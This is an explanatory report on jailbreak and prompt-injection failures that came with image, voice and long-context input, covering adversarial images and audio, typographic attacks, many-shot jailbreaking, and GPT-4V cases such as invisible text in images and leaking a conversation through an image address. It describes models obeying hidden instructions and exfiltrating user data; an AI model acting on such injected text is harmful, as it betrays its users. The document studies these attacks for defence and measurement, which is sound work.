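# Failures That Arrived with Image Input, Voice Input and Long Context Windows in AI Models

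## What counts as a new input, a failure class and a discovery date

Some ways of making a safety-trained AI model misbehave depend on an input that early chatbots could not take: a picture, a spoken sentence, or a prompt as long as several novels. Three cases from 2023 and 2024 make up most of the subject. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave its GPT-4 model image input, and instructions written inside a picture got past safeguards built for typed text. Several developers let their models accept longer prompts, and researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found that filling a very long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests could override a model's refusals. OpenAI then built GPT-4o, which processes speech directly, and researchers began to attack it by voice.

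How long each failure took to surface after the new input arrived, and who found it, depends heavily on definitions. The choice of dates can make the same failure look like a surprise that came months after the release or like something publicly known before it.

### Tokens, encoders and context windows

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers the model can compute with. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, adds that token to the sequence, and repeats. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the scheme used to split it. In OpenAI's announcement *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), a 17-word English greeting drops from 27 tokens under the old scheme to 24 under the new one, while the same greeting in Gujarati drops from 145 to 33.

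In a common design for image input, which the open research model LLaVA uses, an image encoder (a separate neural network trained on pictures) divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each. Another layer converts these vectors to the format of the word vectors. The language model receives the vectors from the picture and the user's text in one sequence and processes them all in the same way. An audio encoder does much the same with short slices of sound.

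A model can process a picture without its contents ever existing as text, which leaves a filter that searches typed words for forbidden phrases with nothing to search. Accounts differ on whether GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 with image input, worked this way. VentureBeat's *What OpenAI's new GPT-4o model means for developers* describes OpenAI's models before GPT-4o as turning images into text first. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company's safety report on the model, makes that unlikely, because it reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4V on text and images together. It also warns that text-based methods cannot search for jailbreaks once their reasoning is inside an image.

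ChatGPT's older voice mode was a transcription pipeline in which one model turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered in text, and another model read the answer aloud. OpenAI gave the average delay with GPT-4 as 5.4 seconds and noted that the pipeline lost tone, background noise and the presence of several speakers. GPT-4o is a native audio model, in which one network processes the sound itself, and it responds in 0.32 seconds on average. OpenAI's newer system, described in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, can listen and speak at the same time.

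The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the vectors from pictures or sound all count towards it. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), windows held about 4,000 tokens, the size of a long essay, at the start of 2023, and some held 1,000,000 or more by April 2024.

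A new input here means any prompt that preceding models could not accept, because of either its kind or its length. A longer context window therefore counts, even though it adds no new modality (a kind of input, such as text, images or audio). Length also affects what a model does. In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining, grows stronger with more examples. Anthropic tested prompts with up to 256 bad examples and found that a model which still refused after a handful could comply after a very large number. A 4,000-token window has little room for such a prompt.

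### Safety training and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chatbot in stages. For GPT-4V, OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word using a very large amount of text and images, and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains the model to produce outputs that human trainers prefer. Safety training, the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, uses far less data than the first stage, and that data is far less varied.

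*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, where a model is trained both to follow instructions and to be safe, but a prompt makes it impossible to do both. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend to a kind of input that safety training did not cover, so it understands the request and answers it instead of refusing.

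The clearest example is Base64, a standard encoding that rewrites text as a string of letters and digits unreadable to most people. GPT-4 had evidently learned Base64 from its training data. On 32 harmful requests, an attack that encoded both question and answer got GPT-4 to comply 34% of the time. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and in 91% of cases its reply was unclear, mostly because it could not make sense of the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from this attack only because it lacked the skill that made GPT-4 vulnerable. One would expect the same pattern when a model learns to read pictures or hear speech.

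Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they guard. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will miss a harmful request encoded in it, and by the same logic a text filter will miss a photograph of the same request.

The evidence for mismatched generalisation is good but indirect. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude. In their tests, GPT-4's compliance fell to 9% when only the question was encoded and to 6% when only the answer was, so an unfamiliar input explains part of the effect, but most of it came from encoding both. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis about something insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning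 Alignment* (2026) reports support for it from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time.

The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) extends both causes to models with image input. Refusal training can still carry over to a new modality, however. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that refusals taught in text transferred almost completely to speech. On existing safety tests, the model's output was safe 99% of the time in text and 100% when a synthetic voice read the tests aloud. OpenAI added that a synthetic voice leaves out intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. The tests also used ordinary forbidden requests rather than determined attempts to break the model. Even so, the result means that researchers can use mismatched generalisation to decide where to look for failures, but not to predict what they will find. Mismatched generalisation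 also fits long contexts less well than pictures or sound, since a long prompt is ordinary text and Anthropic traces the long-context failure to in-context learning.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and failure classes

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or developer. The user may well be the victim. For example, someone might ask for a summary of a web page where one of the pictures contains a line of text instructing the model to recommend a certain shop.

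Simon Willison, the programmer and blogger who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people constantly confuse it with jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). His definition, quoted in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. The untrusted text can come from the person typing or from a third party, and the US standards institute NIST marks that difference in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the taxonomy covers direct and indirect prompt injection as well as misuse violations.

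The distinction matters because the two failures need different fixes. Refusal training addresses requests whose content is harmful. An instruction such as "Recommend this shop" is harmless in content, so a model can resist it only by keeping track of whose instructions it should obey. Text in an image can be used for either kind of attack.

This report dates failure classes rather than single working prompts, because attackers find new prompts daily and developers block old ones. A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause and an input route. One class is the text-in-image attack, which puts written words into a picture so that text safeguards do not detect them. Another is the adversarial perturbation, a small computed change to an image or sound that people barely notice but that alters the model's output. Both can arrive as image files, but they are separate classes because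 the first relies on the model's ability to read and the second on the arithmetic inside the encoder.

Fixing one class of failure can leave a model vulnerable to the others. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack they tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. But at least one of their 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests they tested.

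### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure a failure's strength by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output, as judged by a stated method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing these rates across studies can easily mislead.

The question set matters first. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which does not break a provider's rules on any plausible reading. Models answered 31% to 52% of the set without any attack.

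The number of tries also affects the success rate. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time and the attacker sends it 392 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. One of the studies they criticise gave its preferred method 392 tries per request and a rival method only one, and concluded that the method with 392 tries was better.

The judge, a person or a program that decides whether an answer counts, introduces errors of its own. Let α be the true rate of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measurement is

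expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe systems, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second.

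*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates that varied with phrasing. It used 30 forbidden questions, and two of its authors labelled the answers by hand. The success rate was 0.233 (7 of 30) for the plain questions read aloud, 0.033 with jailbreak texts written for typing, and 0.778 with short stories designed for speech. If the questions are treated as a random sample, 7 of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 41%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) attributes such wide intervals to small evaluations. Sampling error of that size could not explain the gap between 0.033 and 0.778, but it could usually explain a ten-point gap between two papers.

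### Release dates, discovery dates and the lag between them

The discovery lag is the number of days from a capability's release to the discovery of a failure:

discovery lag = discovery date − release date.

It is negative if people knew of the failure first. Both dates on the right-hand side need a choice.

A release can mean the announcement, limited access (when a first group of outside users gets the capability) or general availability. OpenAI announced GPT-4 with image input, or GPT-4V, on 14 March 2023, began limited access that month, and released the feature broadly on 25 September, 195 days after the announcement. Hired testers are best left out of "limited access" because they may start before the public has heard of the product, as they did with GPT-4o. Context windows grew in steps, so a release date for "long context" is of little use without a specific length.

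A discovery can mean any of four events:

- Someone predicts the failure in theory, as Wei and colleagues did when they expected later models to become vulnerable through encodings that GPT-4 could not yet follow.
- Someone shows it on a research model. *Abusing Images and Sounds* (2023) did this in July 2023 for instructions hidden in pictures and recordings, using LLaVA and another open model, PandaGPT.
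- Someone shows it on the released product, as Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, did that October.
- Someone measures it systematically, with a set of questions and a success rate.

All of these are publication dates, and the findings came earlier. OpenAI's report on GPT-4V, published on the day of broad release, already contained tests of jailbreaks in screenshots, and Anthropic briefed other developers on many-shot jailbreaking before it told the public. A lag computed from public dates is therefore an upper limit on the actual lag.

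Suppose, as an invented example, that a company adds video input to a chatbot. It announces the feature on 1 March, opens it to a few hundred customers on 1 May and to everyone on 1 September. A theorist predicts a certain failure on 10 January. A university group shows it on an open model on 15 April, one of the early customers shows it on the product on 20 June, and a systematic measurement follows on 10 October. The lags in days are:

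| | Predicted in theory | Shown on a research model | Shown on the product | Measured systematically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From announcement | −50 | +45 | +111 | +223 |
| From limited access | −111 | −16 | +50 | +162 |
| From general availability | −234 | −139 | −73 | +39 |

Six of the twelve figures are negative and six are positive, though all of them describe one failure in one product. A critic could accurately write that the failure went unmeasured for seven months, and the company's defenders could just as accurately write that researchers had warned of it nearly eight months before the general public could use the feature.

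The choice of dates should depend on the question. If the question is whether a developer could have known about a flaw in time, the report should compare the earliest prediction or research demonstration with the date of general availability. If it is how long a flaw went unnoticed in a product people were using, the report should compare the first demonstration on that product with the date limited access began.

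In real cases, the lag depends just as much on which date it is measured from. Shen and colleagues published on 29 May 2024, 16 days after OpenAI announced GPT-4o but before its new voice mode reached subscribers, so the lag is positive from the announcement and negative from either later date. They may also have tested the old transcription pipeline, in which case their result gives a discovery date for a failure of a different system.

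## Attacks on images and sound known before GPT-4V

When OpenAI released GPT-4V broadly in September 2023, researchers had been fooling neural networks with altered images for almost ten years, and speech recognisers for at least seven. Most of that work concerned systems that could only label a picture or transcribe a recording. In the summer of 2023, several groups applied the same methods to open chat models that accept images, where a successful attack could control a whole answer.

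### Small changes to images

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and outputs a label such as "dog" or "bus". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network give a correctly classified picture a wrong label of their choice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. For every network and every picture they tried, they found one that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a random selection of their altered photographs as ostriches.

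Random noise reduces accuracy far less than computed changes do. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of the classifications were still correct. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with simple arithmetic. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n input values xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. If an attacker adds a small change ηᵢ to each value, the new score is

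Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + ηᵢ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢηᵢ.

Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. The attacker does best by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, because every product wᵢηᵢ is then positive. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

ε × m × n.

The visibility of the change depends on ε, which stays fixed. The effect on the score also grows with n, the number of input values, which is very large for pictures.

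In an invented example, a colour picture measures 224 by 224 pixels and has three colour values per pixel, so n is 150,528. If ε is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and m is 0.01, the change to each value adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but together the changes add 5.9. That is enough to move a probability from 5% to 95% in a classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, with a typical total of about ε × m × √n, or 0.015, if the weights are all of similar size.

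A deep network is not linear, but anyone who has its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can compute a gradient, which gives for each input value how much a slight increase would raise the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by ε in the direction that raises the error:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the error and ∇ₓJ its gradient. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. These changes were large enough to see, though people could still read the digits easily. Training the network on altered digits as well as clean ones cut the error rate to 17.9%. When the retrained network did make a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

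The linear explanation is exact for a linear classifier but disputed for deep networks. If it held for them, a network's output should change almost linearly between a picture and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined this path and found that the output along it consisted of many separate linear pieces. The attack works whether or not the explanation is right, and it depends on having many finely adjustable input values and access to the gradient.

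An attacker without access to a model's weights can compute adversarial examples on a different model and hope they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with six classifiers trained to recognize digits. Depending on the pair, the second classifier got between 2% and 87% of the examples wrong, so results on one model were a poor guide to results on another.

### Hidden commands in sound

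Speech recognisers typically cut a recording into slices of about 20 milliseconds and extract a few features from each, mainly the dominant frequencies. This discards much of the sound that people rely on to understand speech. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues removed the sound that only people need, leaving commands that phones recognised but listeners took for noise.

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, tested the method under more realistic conditions. They played commands through loudspeakers about three metres from an iPhone and an Android phone running Google Now, with recorded background noise, and paid online workers to write down what they heard. The results varied a great deal between commands:

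| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, obfuscated | People, normal speech | People, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The first command was well hidden, but people understood the third far more often than the phones did. The workers knew that the recordings might be distorted and could replay them, so a passer-by would probably have understood less. The attackers needed no inside knowledge of Google's recogniser, because they could play it a recording, see whether it worked and adjust. With full knowledge of a recogniser's internals, Carlini and colleagues could also produce commands that listeners could not understand at all.

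*DolphinAttack* used a flaw in the microphone instead of the recogniser. The attackers shifted spoken commands to frequencies above 20 kHz, which people cannot hear. A microphone's output is not perfectly proportional to the incoming sound and includes a small component that behaves like the sound squared. If s(t) is the command and ω an ultrasonic frequency, the transmitted sound is (1 + s(t)) × cos(ωt), and its square is

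½(1 + s(t))² + ½(1 + s(t))² × cos(2ωt).

The first term contains s(t) at its ordinary frequency, so the recogniser receives the command as normal speech. *DolphinAttack* (2017) reports successful attacks on Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. The attackers started a FaceTime call on an iPhone and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. The survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) gives the longest attack distance as about 175 cm. Because the vulnerability is in the hardware, a better speech recogniser would not remove it.

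Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, extended computed perturbations from images to speech. The best earlier attack of this kind could only make a recogniser output a phrase that sounded similar to the real one. Their attack could make it output any phrase they chose. They also made DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, transcribe music as speech and real speech as silence. Unlike the attacks on phone assistants, this one needed the model's weights.

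By 2018, researchers had attacked voice products in three ways, two of which worked on devices people owned. The worst result was an unwanted command, because the assistants of the time could do little besides carry out commands. None of them had safety training for an attacker to override.

### Written words in pictures

OpenAI released CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, on 5 January 2021. On 4 March, OpenAI researchers described a failure that anyone could reproduce with pen and paper. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack.

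Researchers found this attack on CLIP while studying the inside of the network. Some of CLIP's artificial neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so a word in the picture can count as evidence that the thing is there. An attacker does not need the weights or any computation to exploit this.

CLIP could only choose among labels that its user supplied, so a word written in an image could make it choose the wrong label but could not make it follow an instruction. That limit disappeared when developers connected CLIP's image encoder to a language model trained to follow instructions, as in LLaVA (2023).

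### Attacks on open chat models in 2023

Four groups attacked open chat models with image input between June and September 2023. Few people had access to GPT-4's image input at the time, so the groups used models with published weights, such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, where they could compute the gradient from the model's answer back to the pixels.

In June 2023, Qi, Henderson and colleagues showed in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that a single image could weaken a model's refusals in general. They collected 66 hateful sentences and adjusted an image to make MiniGPT-4 as likely as possible to produce them. They then gave the model this image with 40 harmful instructions and judged ten answers to each by hand. With an ordinary picture of a panda, the model complied with 26% of requests for attacks on social groups and 50% of requests about violence or crime.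 With the strongest image, which they could alter without limit, the figures were 79% and 84%. The 66 sentences contained no instructions for crimes, so the image had done more than make the model repeat them.

MiniGPT-4 was a weak target, given its 50% result with an ordinary picture. A revised version of the paper added a harder test on a LLaVA model built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained much more thoroughly to refuse harmful requests. An automated scorer rated 9% of this model's continuations of provocative text as toxic without an attack, and 52% with an attack image computed on the model itself. Images computed on MiniGPT-4 and on a third model, InstructBLIP, raised the toxic share to only 18% and 21%. The attack transferred better between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share the same language model. Images computed on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's toxic outputs from 34%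 to 58%, close to the 61% for images computed on InstructBLIP itself.

Qi and colleagues also tried a defence that adds noise to an image and then restores it with an image generator. When the image had been altered without limit, this reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's outputs that were toxic from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with no attack. The defence worked less well on the most lightly altered image, where 38% to 50% of outputs remained toxic. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew about the defence might get around it.

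Shortly after Qi and colleagues' paper, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) published *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, which compared attacks through images with attacks through text. They first used existing methods to search for strings of words that would make Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, output a chosen toxic phrase. The best method succeeded 8% of the time. This could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the search methods were poor, so they built test cases on the older model GPT-2 that they knew had solutions. The better method solved only 11% of them, so its failures on Vicuna were not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

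Their image attacks succeeded every time on all three open systems. Their definition of success was generous, because an answer counted if it contained the target phrase of one to three tokens, whatever else it said. They also found that small design choices affected how much an image had to be changed, with LLaVA requiring much smaller changes than the other two. The paper puts the difference at up to ten times, though the averages it reports differ by a factor of three to four and a half.

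Goodfellow and colleagues' formula explains why attackers can search pictures more easily than text. A picture has many values that they can adjust by tiny amounts, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word. Qi and colleagues calculated that a picture that takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 has about 10^362,507 possible versions, compared with at most 10^128 for 32 tokens of text. In their comparison, the text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and was still weaker.

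*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) tested prompt injection through images and sound. In its scenario, someone receives a picture or an audio clip by email and asks a chatbot to describe it. The attacker has altered the file so that the model's first reply includes an instruction the attacker chose, such as to talk like a pirate. The reply then becomes part of the conversation, and the model follows the instruction in later answers. The paper demonstrates this with images on LLaVA and with sound on PandaGPT. In a simpler attack, an altered image or sound made PandaGPT output a phishing message.

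Their examples are proofs of concept without success rates. The victim could also see the instruction in the first reply, so the attack was not stealthy. It was still well known by August 2023, when the survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* listed instructions hidden in images and sounds among the threats to language models.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, supplied the missing measurements in September. They computed images for four purposes: to make LLaVA output a fixed sentence with a malicious link, to make it copy the user's prompt into an email command, to override its refusals, and to make it answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. For the last purpose they had no set of example answers, so they adjusted the image until the model's predictions matched those it made when it read the false claim as text. They tested each image on requests that they had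 not used to compute it. These are the results in the 2024 conference version, by the largest change allowed to any colour value on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Largest change | Fixed sentence | Leaked prompt | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
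| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

Three of the four attacks worked with a change of 4 in 255, which is barely visible. The false-fact attack needed much larger changes, and its 85% result is based on only 20 questions. An attacker who controlled 7% of the picture, in a fixed place, could still make the model produce the fixed sentence 95% of the time. This matters for assistants that read screenshots, since an advertisement on a web page might fill that much of the screen.

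Bailey and colleagues concluded that images were a stronger route of attack than text. Their figures support this for exact control of the output, where the best text attack then available produced the fixed sentence 13.5% of the time and never leaked the prompt. The gap was smaller for jailbreaks, which succeeded 82% of the time with text and 92% with images. Carlini and colleagues had conjectured in June that better text attacks would catch up, and for jailbreaks they largely had by the time of this comparison. An attacker with the model's weights could by then get past refusals effectively without using images.

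The images of Bailey and colleagues worked only on the models they were computed on. An image computed on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another open model, and the reverse also failed. An image computed on two models at once worked on both (99.8% and 80.6%) but scored 0% on BLIP-2. Qi and colleagues found that their images partly carried over to other models, but they counted any rise in toxic output, while Bailey and colleagues required the model to reproduce a whole sentence exactly.

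### What a developer could have predicted by September 2023

A developer who published a model's weights could expect computed images to defeat its safety training. Every group that tried this on an open model had succeeded, and nobody had a reliable defense. Bailey and colleagues cited a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist small perturbations, where the best accuracy had risen only from 65.9% to 70.7% in almost three years.

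The developer of a closed model could predict less about computed images. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4V cites Qi and colleagues, so the company knew of the attack by the model's broad release. But no outsider could compute a gradient through GPT-4V. An attacker would have to build the image on an open model, and the evidence that such images also work on other models was thin and mixed, even between open models. A product may also compress or resize pictures before the model receives them. Bailey and colleagues found that added noise and JPEG compression weakened some of their images, though those computed to work anywhere in a picture were hard to disable.

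The danger of words written in a picture was much easier to foresee. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried the obvious method, adding a written prompt to an image or a spoken one to a recording, and it failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT. They noted in July 2023 that it might work on models trained to read text in images or to follow voice commands. OpenAI was about to release a model that could read text in images, and its researchers had shown in 2021 that a handwritten label could make CLIP misidentify an object. Carlini and colleagues wrote in June 2023 that audio and other new inputs could bring new vulnerabilities, and Qi and colleagues warned that safety training on text would not automatically protect other modalities.

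This earlier work could not show how often GPT-4V would obey a written instruction in a picture, or whether it would refuse a harmful request written in one. Both depended on training data and filters that only OpenAI could inspect. Outsiders could test the model with a picture editor and an account with image input, but most people could not get such an account until the broad release.

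## Image attacks found around the release of GPT-4V in 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and began offering it to ChatGPT subscribers on 25 September 2023. By then the company had tested the model with jailbreaks in screenshots and added a filter that reads text in images. Users still got GPT-4V to obey instructions written in pictures within three weeks of the release, and the first systematic studies followed in November.

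### How GPT-4V reached the public

Early access began in March 2023 with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. Nearly 200 of its users tried a tool that describes photographs. By September the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI also worked with more than a thousand alpha testers over three months. It sampled their traffic from July and August to see how people used the model to identify strangers, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots.

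OpenAI does not mention searching this traffic for jailbreaks or hidden instructions. The concerns it reports from Be My Eyes testers were mostly about errors, such as a menu item the model had made up. Thousands of people therefore used GPT-4V for months before its general release, but their use produced little published evidence about deliberate attacks.

OpenAI promised Plus and Enterprise customers image input within two weeks, by about 9 October, in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak*. It had shown the feature earlier in the year but held it back until it better understood how people might misuse it, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and talk to some users*.

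The public could already send pictures to two other chatbots. Google's Bard accepted them from 13 July, at first only with prompts in English (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023, *Bard's latest update*). Five days later, Mehdi and Spataro (2023) wrote in *Furthering our AI ambitions* that Microsoft had begun to roll out image upload in Bing Chat and that the feature used OpenAI's GPT-4. Some members of the public could therefore try GPT-4's image input up to 69 days before ChatGPT offered it on 25 September, although Microsoft's filters and instructions may have affected the answers.

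### What OpenAI tested and fixed before the release

OpenAI expected attackers to put jailbreaks into images, so it turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots and gave them to the model. Its safety report compares an early version of GPT-4V with the launch version on one such screenshot, but its text gives no success rate for the whole set. The report cites Qi and colleagues for the danger of image jailbreaks, although their images contained computed pixel changes rather than written instructions, and it describes no test of such changes.

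OpenAI also tried requests in which pictures replaced up to two words, such as a knife in place of "kill". It called these pictures image synonyms and used them for both training and testing. For the training data, GPT-4 picked the two most harmful phrases in each request, OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web, and people removed the poor examples. The aim was to teach the model to refuse requests whose text and pictures were harmful only in combination.

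OpenAI also used a separate safeguard outside the model. It ran each image through an optical character recognition (OCR) tool, which extracts written text, and then scored the text for harmful content. A forbidden question in a picture would then get much the same check as a typed one.

One of the safety report's two headline figures is that, after the additional training, 97.2% of the model's answers to requests for illicit advice were refusals. OpenAI used its own test requests and does not say how many there were, how it built them, or what the refusal rate was before the training. If it built them in the same way as the training examples, the figure mainly shows that the model had learned to recognise that kind of prompt.

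The other figure is a 100% refusal rate on screenshots, which was OpenAI's internal target. The screenshots came from a set of text requests that the model should refuse, and the result is for the model and the surrounding refusal system together. It does not show that the model alone refused everything, nor that the system stopped every jailbreak. The number of screenshots also matters. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

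(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 5%, so a perfect score on 100 screenshots is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

Outside experts working with OpenAI had found that images could get around GPT-4V's refusals. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a hate figure when testers supplied a picture without the name. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases but not all. The experts also found that the order of several pictures could change an answer. When asked which US state to move to, the model favoured the one whose flag came first. OpenAI wrote that it expected to discover many more such weaknesses once the model was in broad use.

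In nearly all the security tests, the attacker was the user. OpenAI lists no test of prompt injection through an image supplied by someone else. The moderation score offered little protection against such injections, because the injected instructions need not contain anything harmful.

### Instructions hidden in pictures, July to October 2023

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated prompt injection through an image on 14 July 2023, one day after Bard began to accept images. He asked Bard to describe a picture that contained written instructions. Bard followed them and played a harmless prank on him. In *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard*, Rehberger (2023) wrote that he and others had long wondered whether this would work, and that he thought it worth exploring how well an attacker could hide the text.

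Rehberger's (2023) slides for the HITCON security conference, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list both Bing Chat and Bard as having this weakness. Bing Chat used GPT-4, so the weakness may have been public on a GPT-4 product before ChatGPT accepted images, depending on when he tested it.

On 14 October, Willison collected several demonstrations that users had posted after getting GPT-4V in ChatGPT. In the simplest, Meet Patel asked the model to describe a picture that contained a written instruction to stop describing it and say hello. The model responded with "hello" instead of a description.

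Riley Goodside gave GPT-4V an image that looked like an empty white square. It contained off-white text, invisible to people, that told the model to say it didn't know and to advertise a sale at a cosmetics shop. The model did both. Daniel Feldman put a similar hidden instruction on a résumé, and the model recommended hiring the candidate. According to The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image*, Feldman said the attack did not always work and depended on the exact position of the words.

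Rehberger's demonstration on GPT-4V was more serious because it leaked private data. ChatGPT could display images from other websites. The user's browser loads such an image by sending a request to its address, which can include extra text. Rehberger uploaded a cartoon with instructions in its speech bubbles, which made the model write an image address containing a summary of the conversation so far. When ChatGPT tried to display the image, the browser sent the summary to a server Rehberger controlled, and his video showed it arriving in the server's logs.

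Andrew Burkard's example, also in The Decoder's article, was a jailbreak. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V not to comment on people in photographs, but when Burkard presented a photograph of OpenAI's executives as a painting, the model made fun of them.

These examples show that the September safeguards did not cover instructions with harmless content. People shared the examples because the attacks worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Feldman's comment suggests that at least the hidden-text attack was unreliable.

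Most of what the October posts showed had been predictable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suspected in July that models able to read well would follow written instructions in pictures, and Rehberger had confirmed it on Bard. The method for leaking data was known even earlier. On 14 April, Willison (2023) shared Roman Samoilenko's description of a text-only attack that could make ChatGPT leak a conversation through a picture address. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports that Samoilenko and Rehberger had found the flaw independently. OpenAI had known of it since Rehberger reported it in early April. Willison was still surprised that it worked with GPT-4V, because he had assumed that OpenAI would block pictures used this way.

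OpenAI began to fix the leak only in December 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. ChatGPT started checking whether a picture's address was safe before displaying the picture. Willison (2023) found this strange, since OpenAI could have blocked all pictures from outside websites. Image input had given attackers a new way to deliver the instructions, but the leak depended on an ordinary flaw in how ChatGPT displayed answers, which OpenAI could repair without changing the model.

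The near-invisible text is the attack OpenAI seems least likely to have expected. The Decoder inferred that OpenAI had not expected it because the company's safety report does not mention low-contrast text. That omission is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew, and Rehberger had publicly raised the possibility in July. Hiding the text mattered mainly because it deceived the user, who had no reason to distrust a seemingly blank picture or ordinary résumé.

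### FigStep and MM-SafetyBench

Two systematic studies of jailbreaks through images appeared in November 2023. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran et al., 2023) put a forbidden request into an image as text and paired it with a harmless typed request to complete what the image showed. The attack requires no access to a model's weights and almost no computation.

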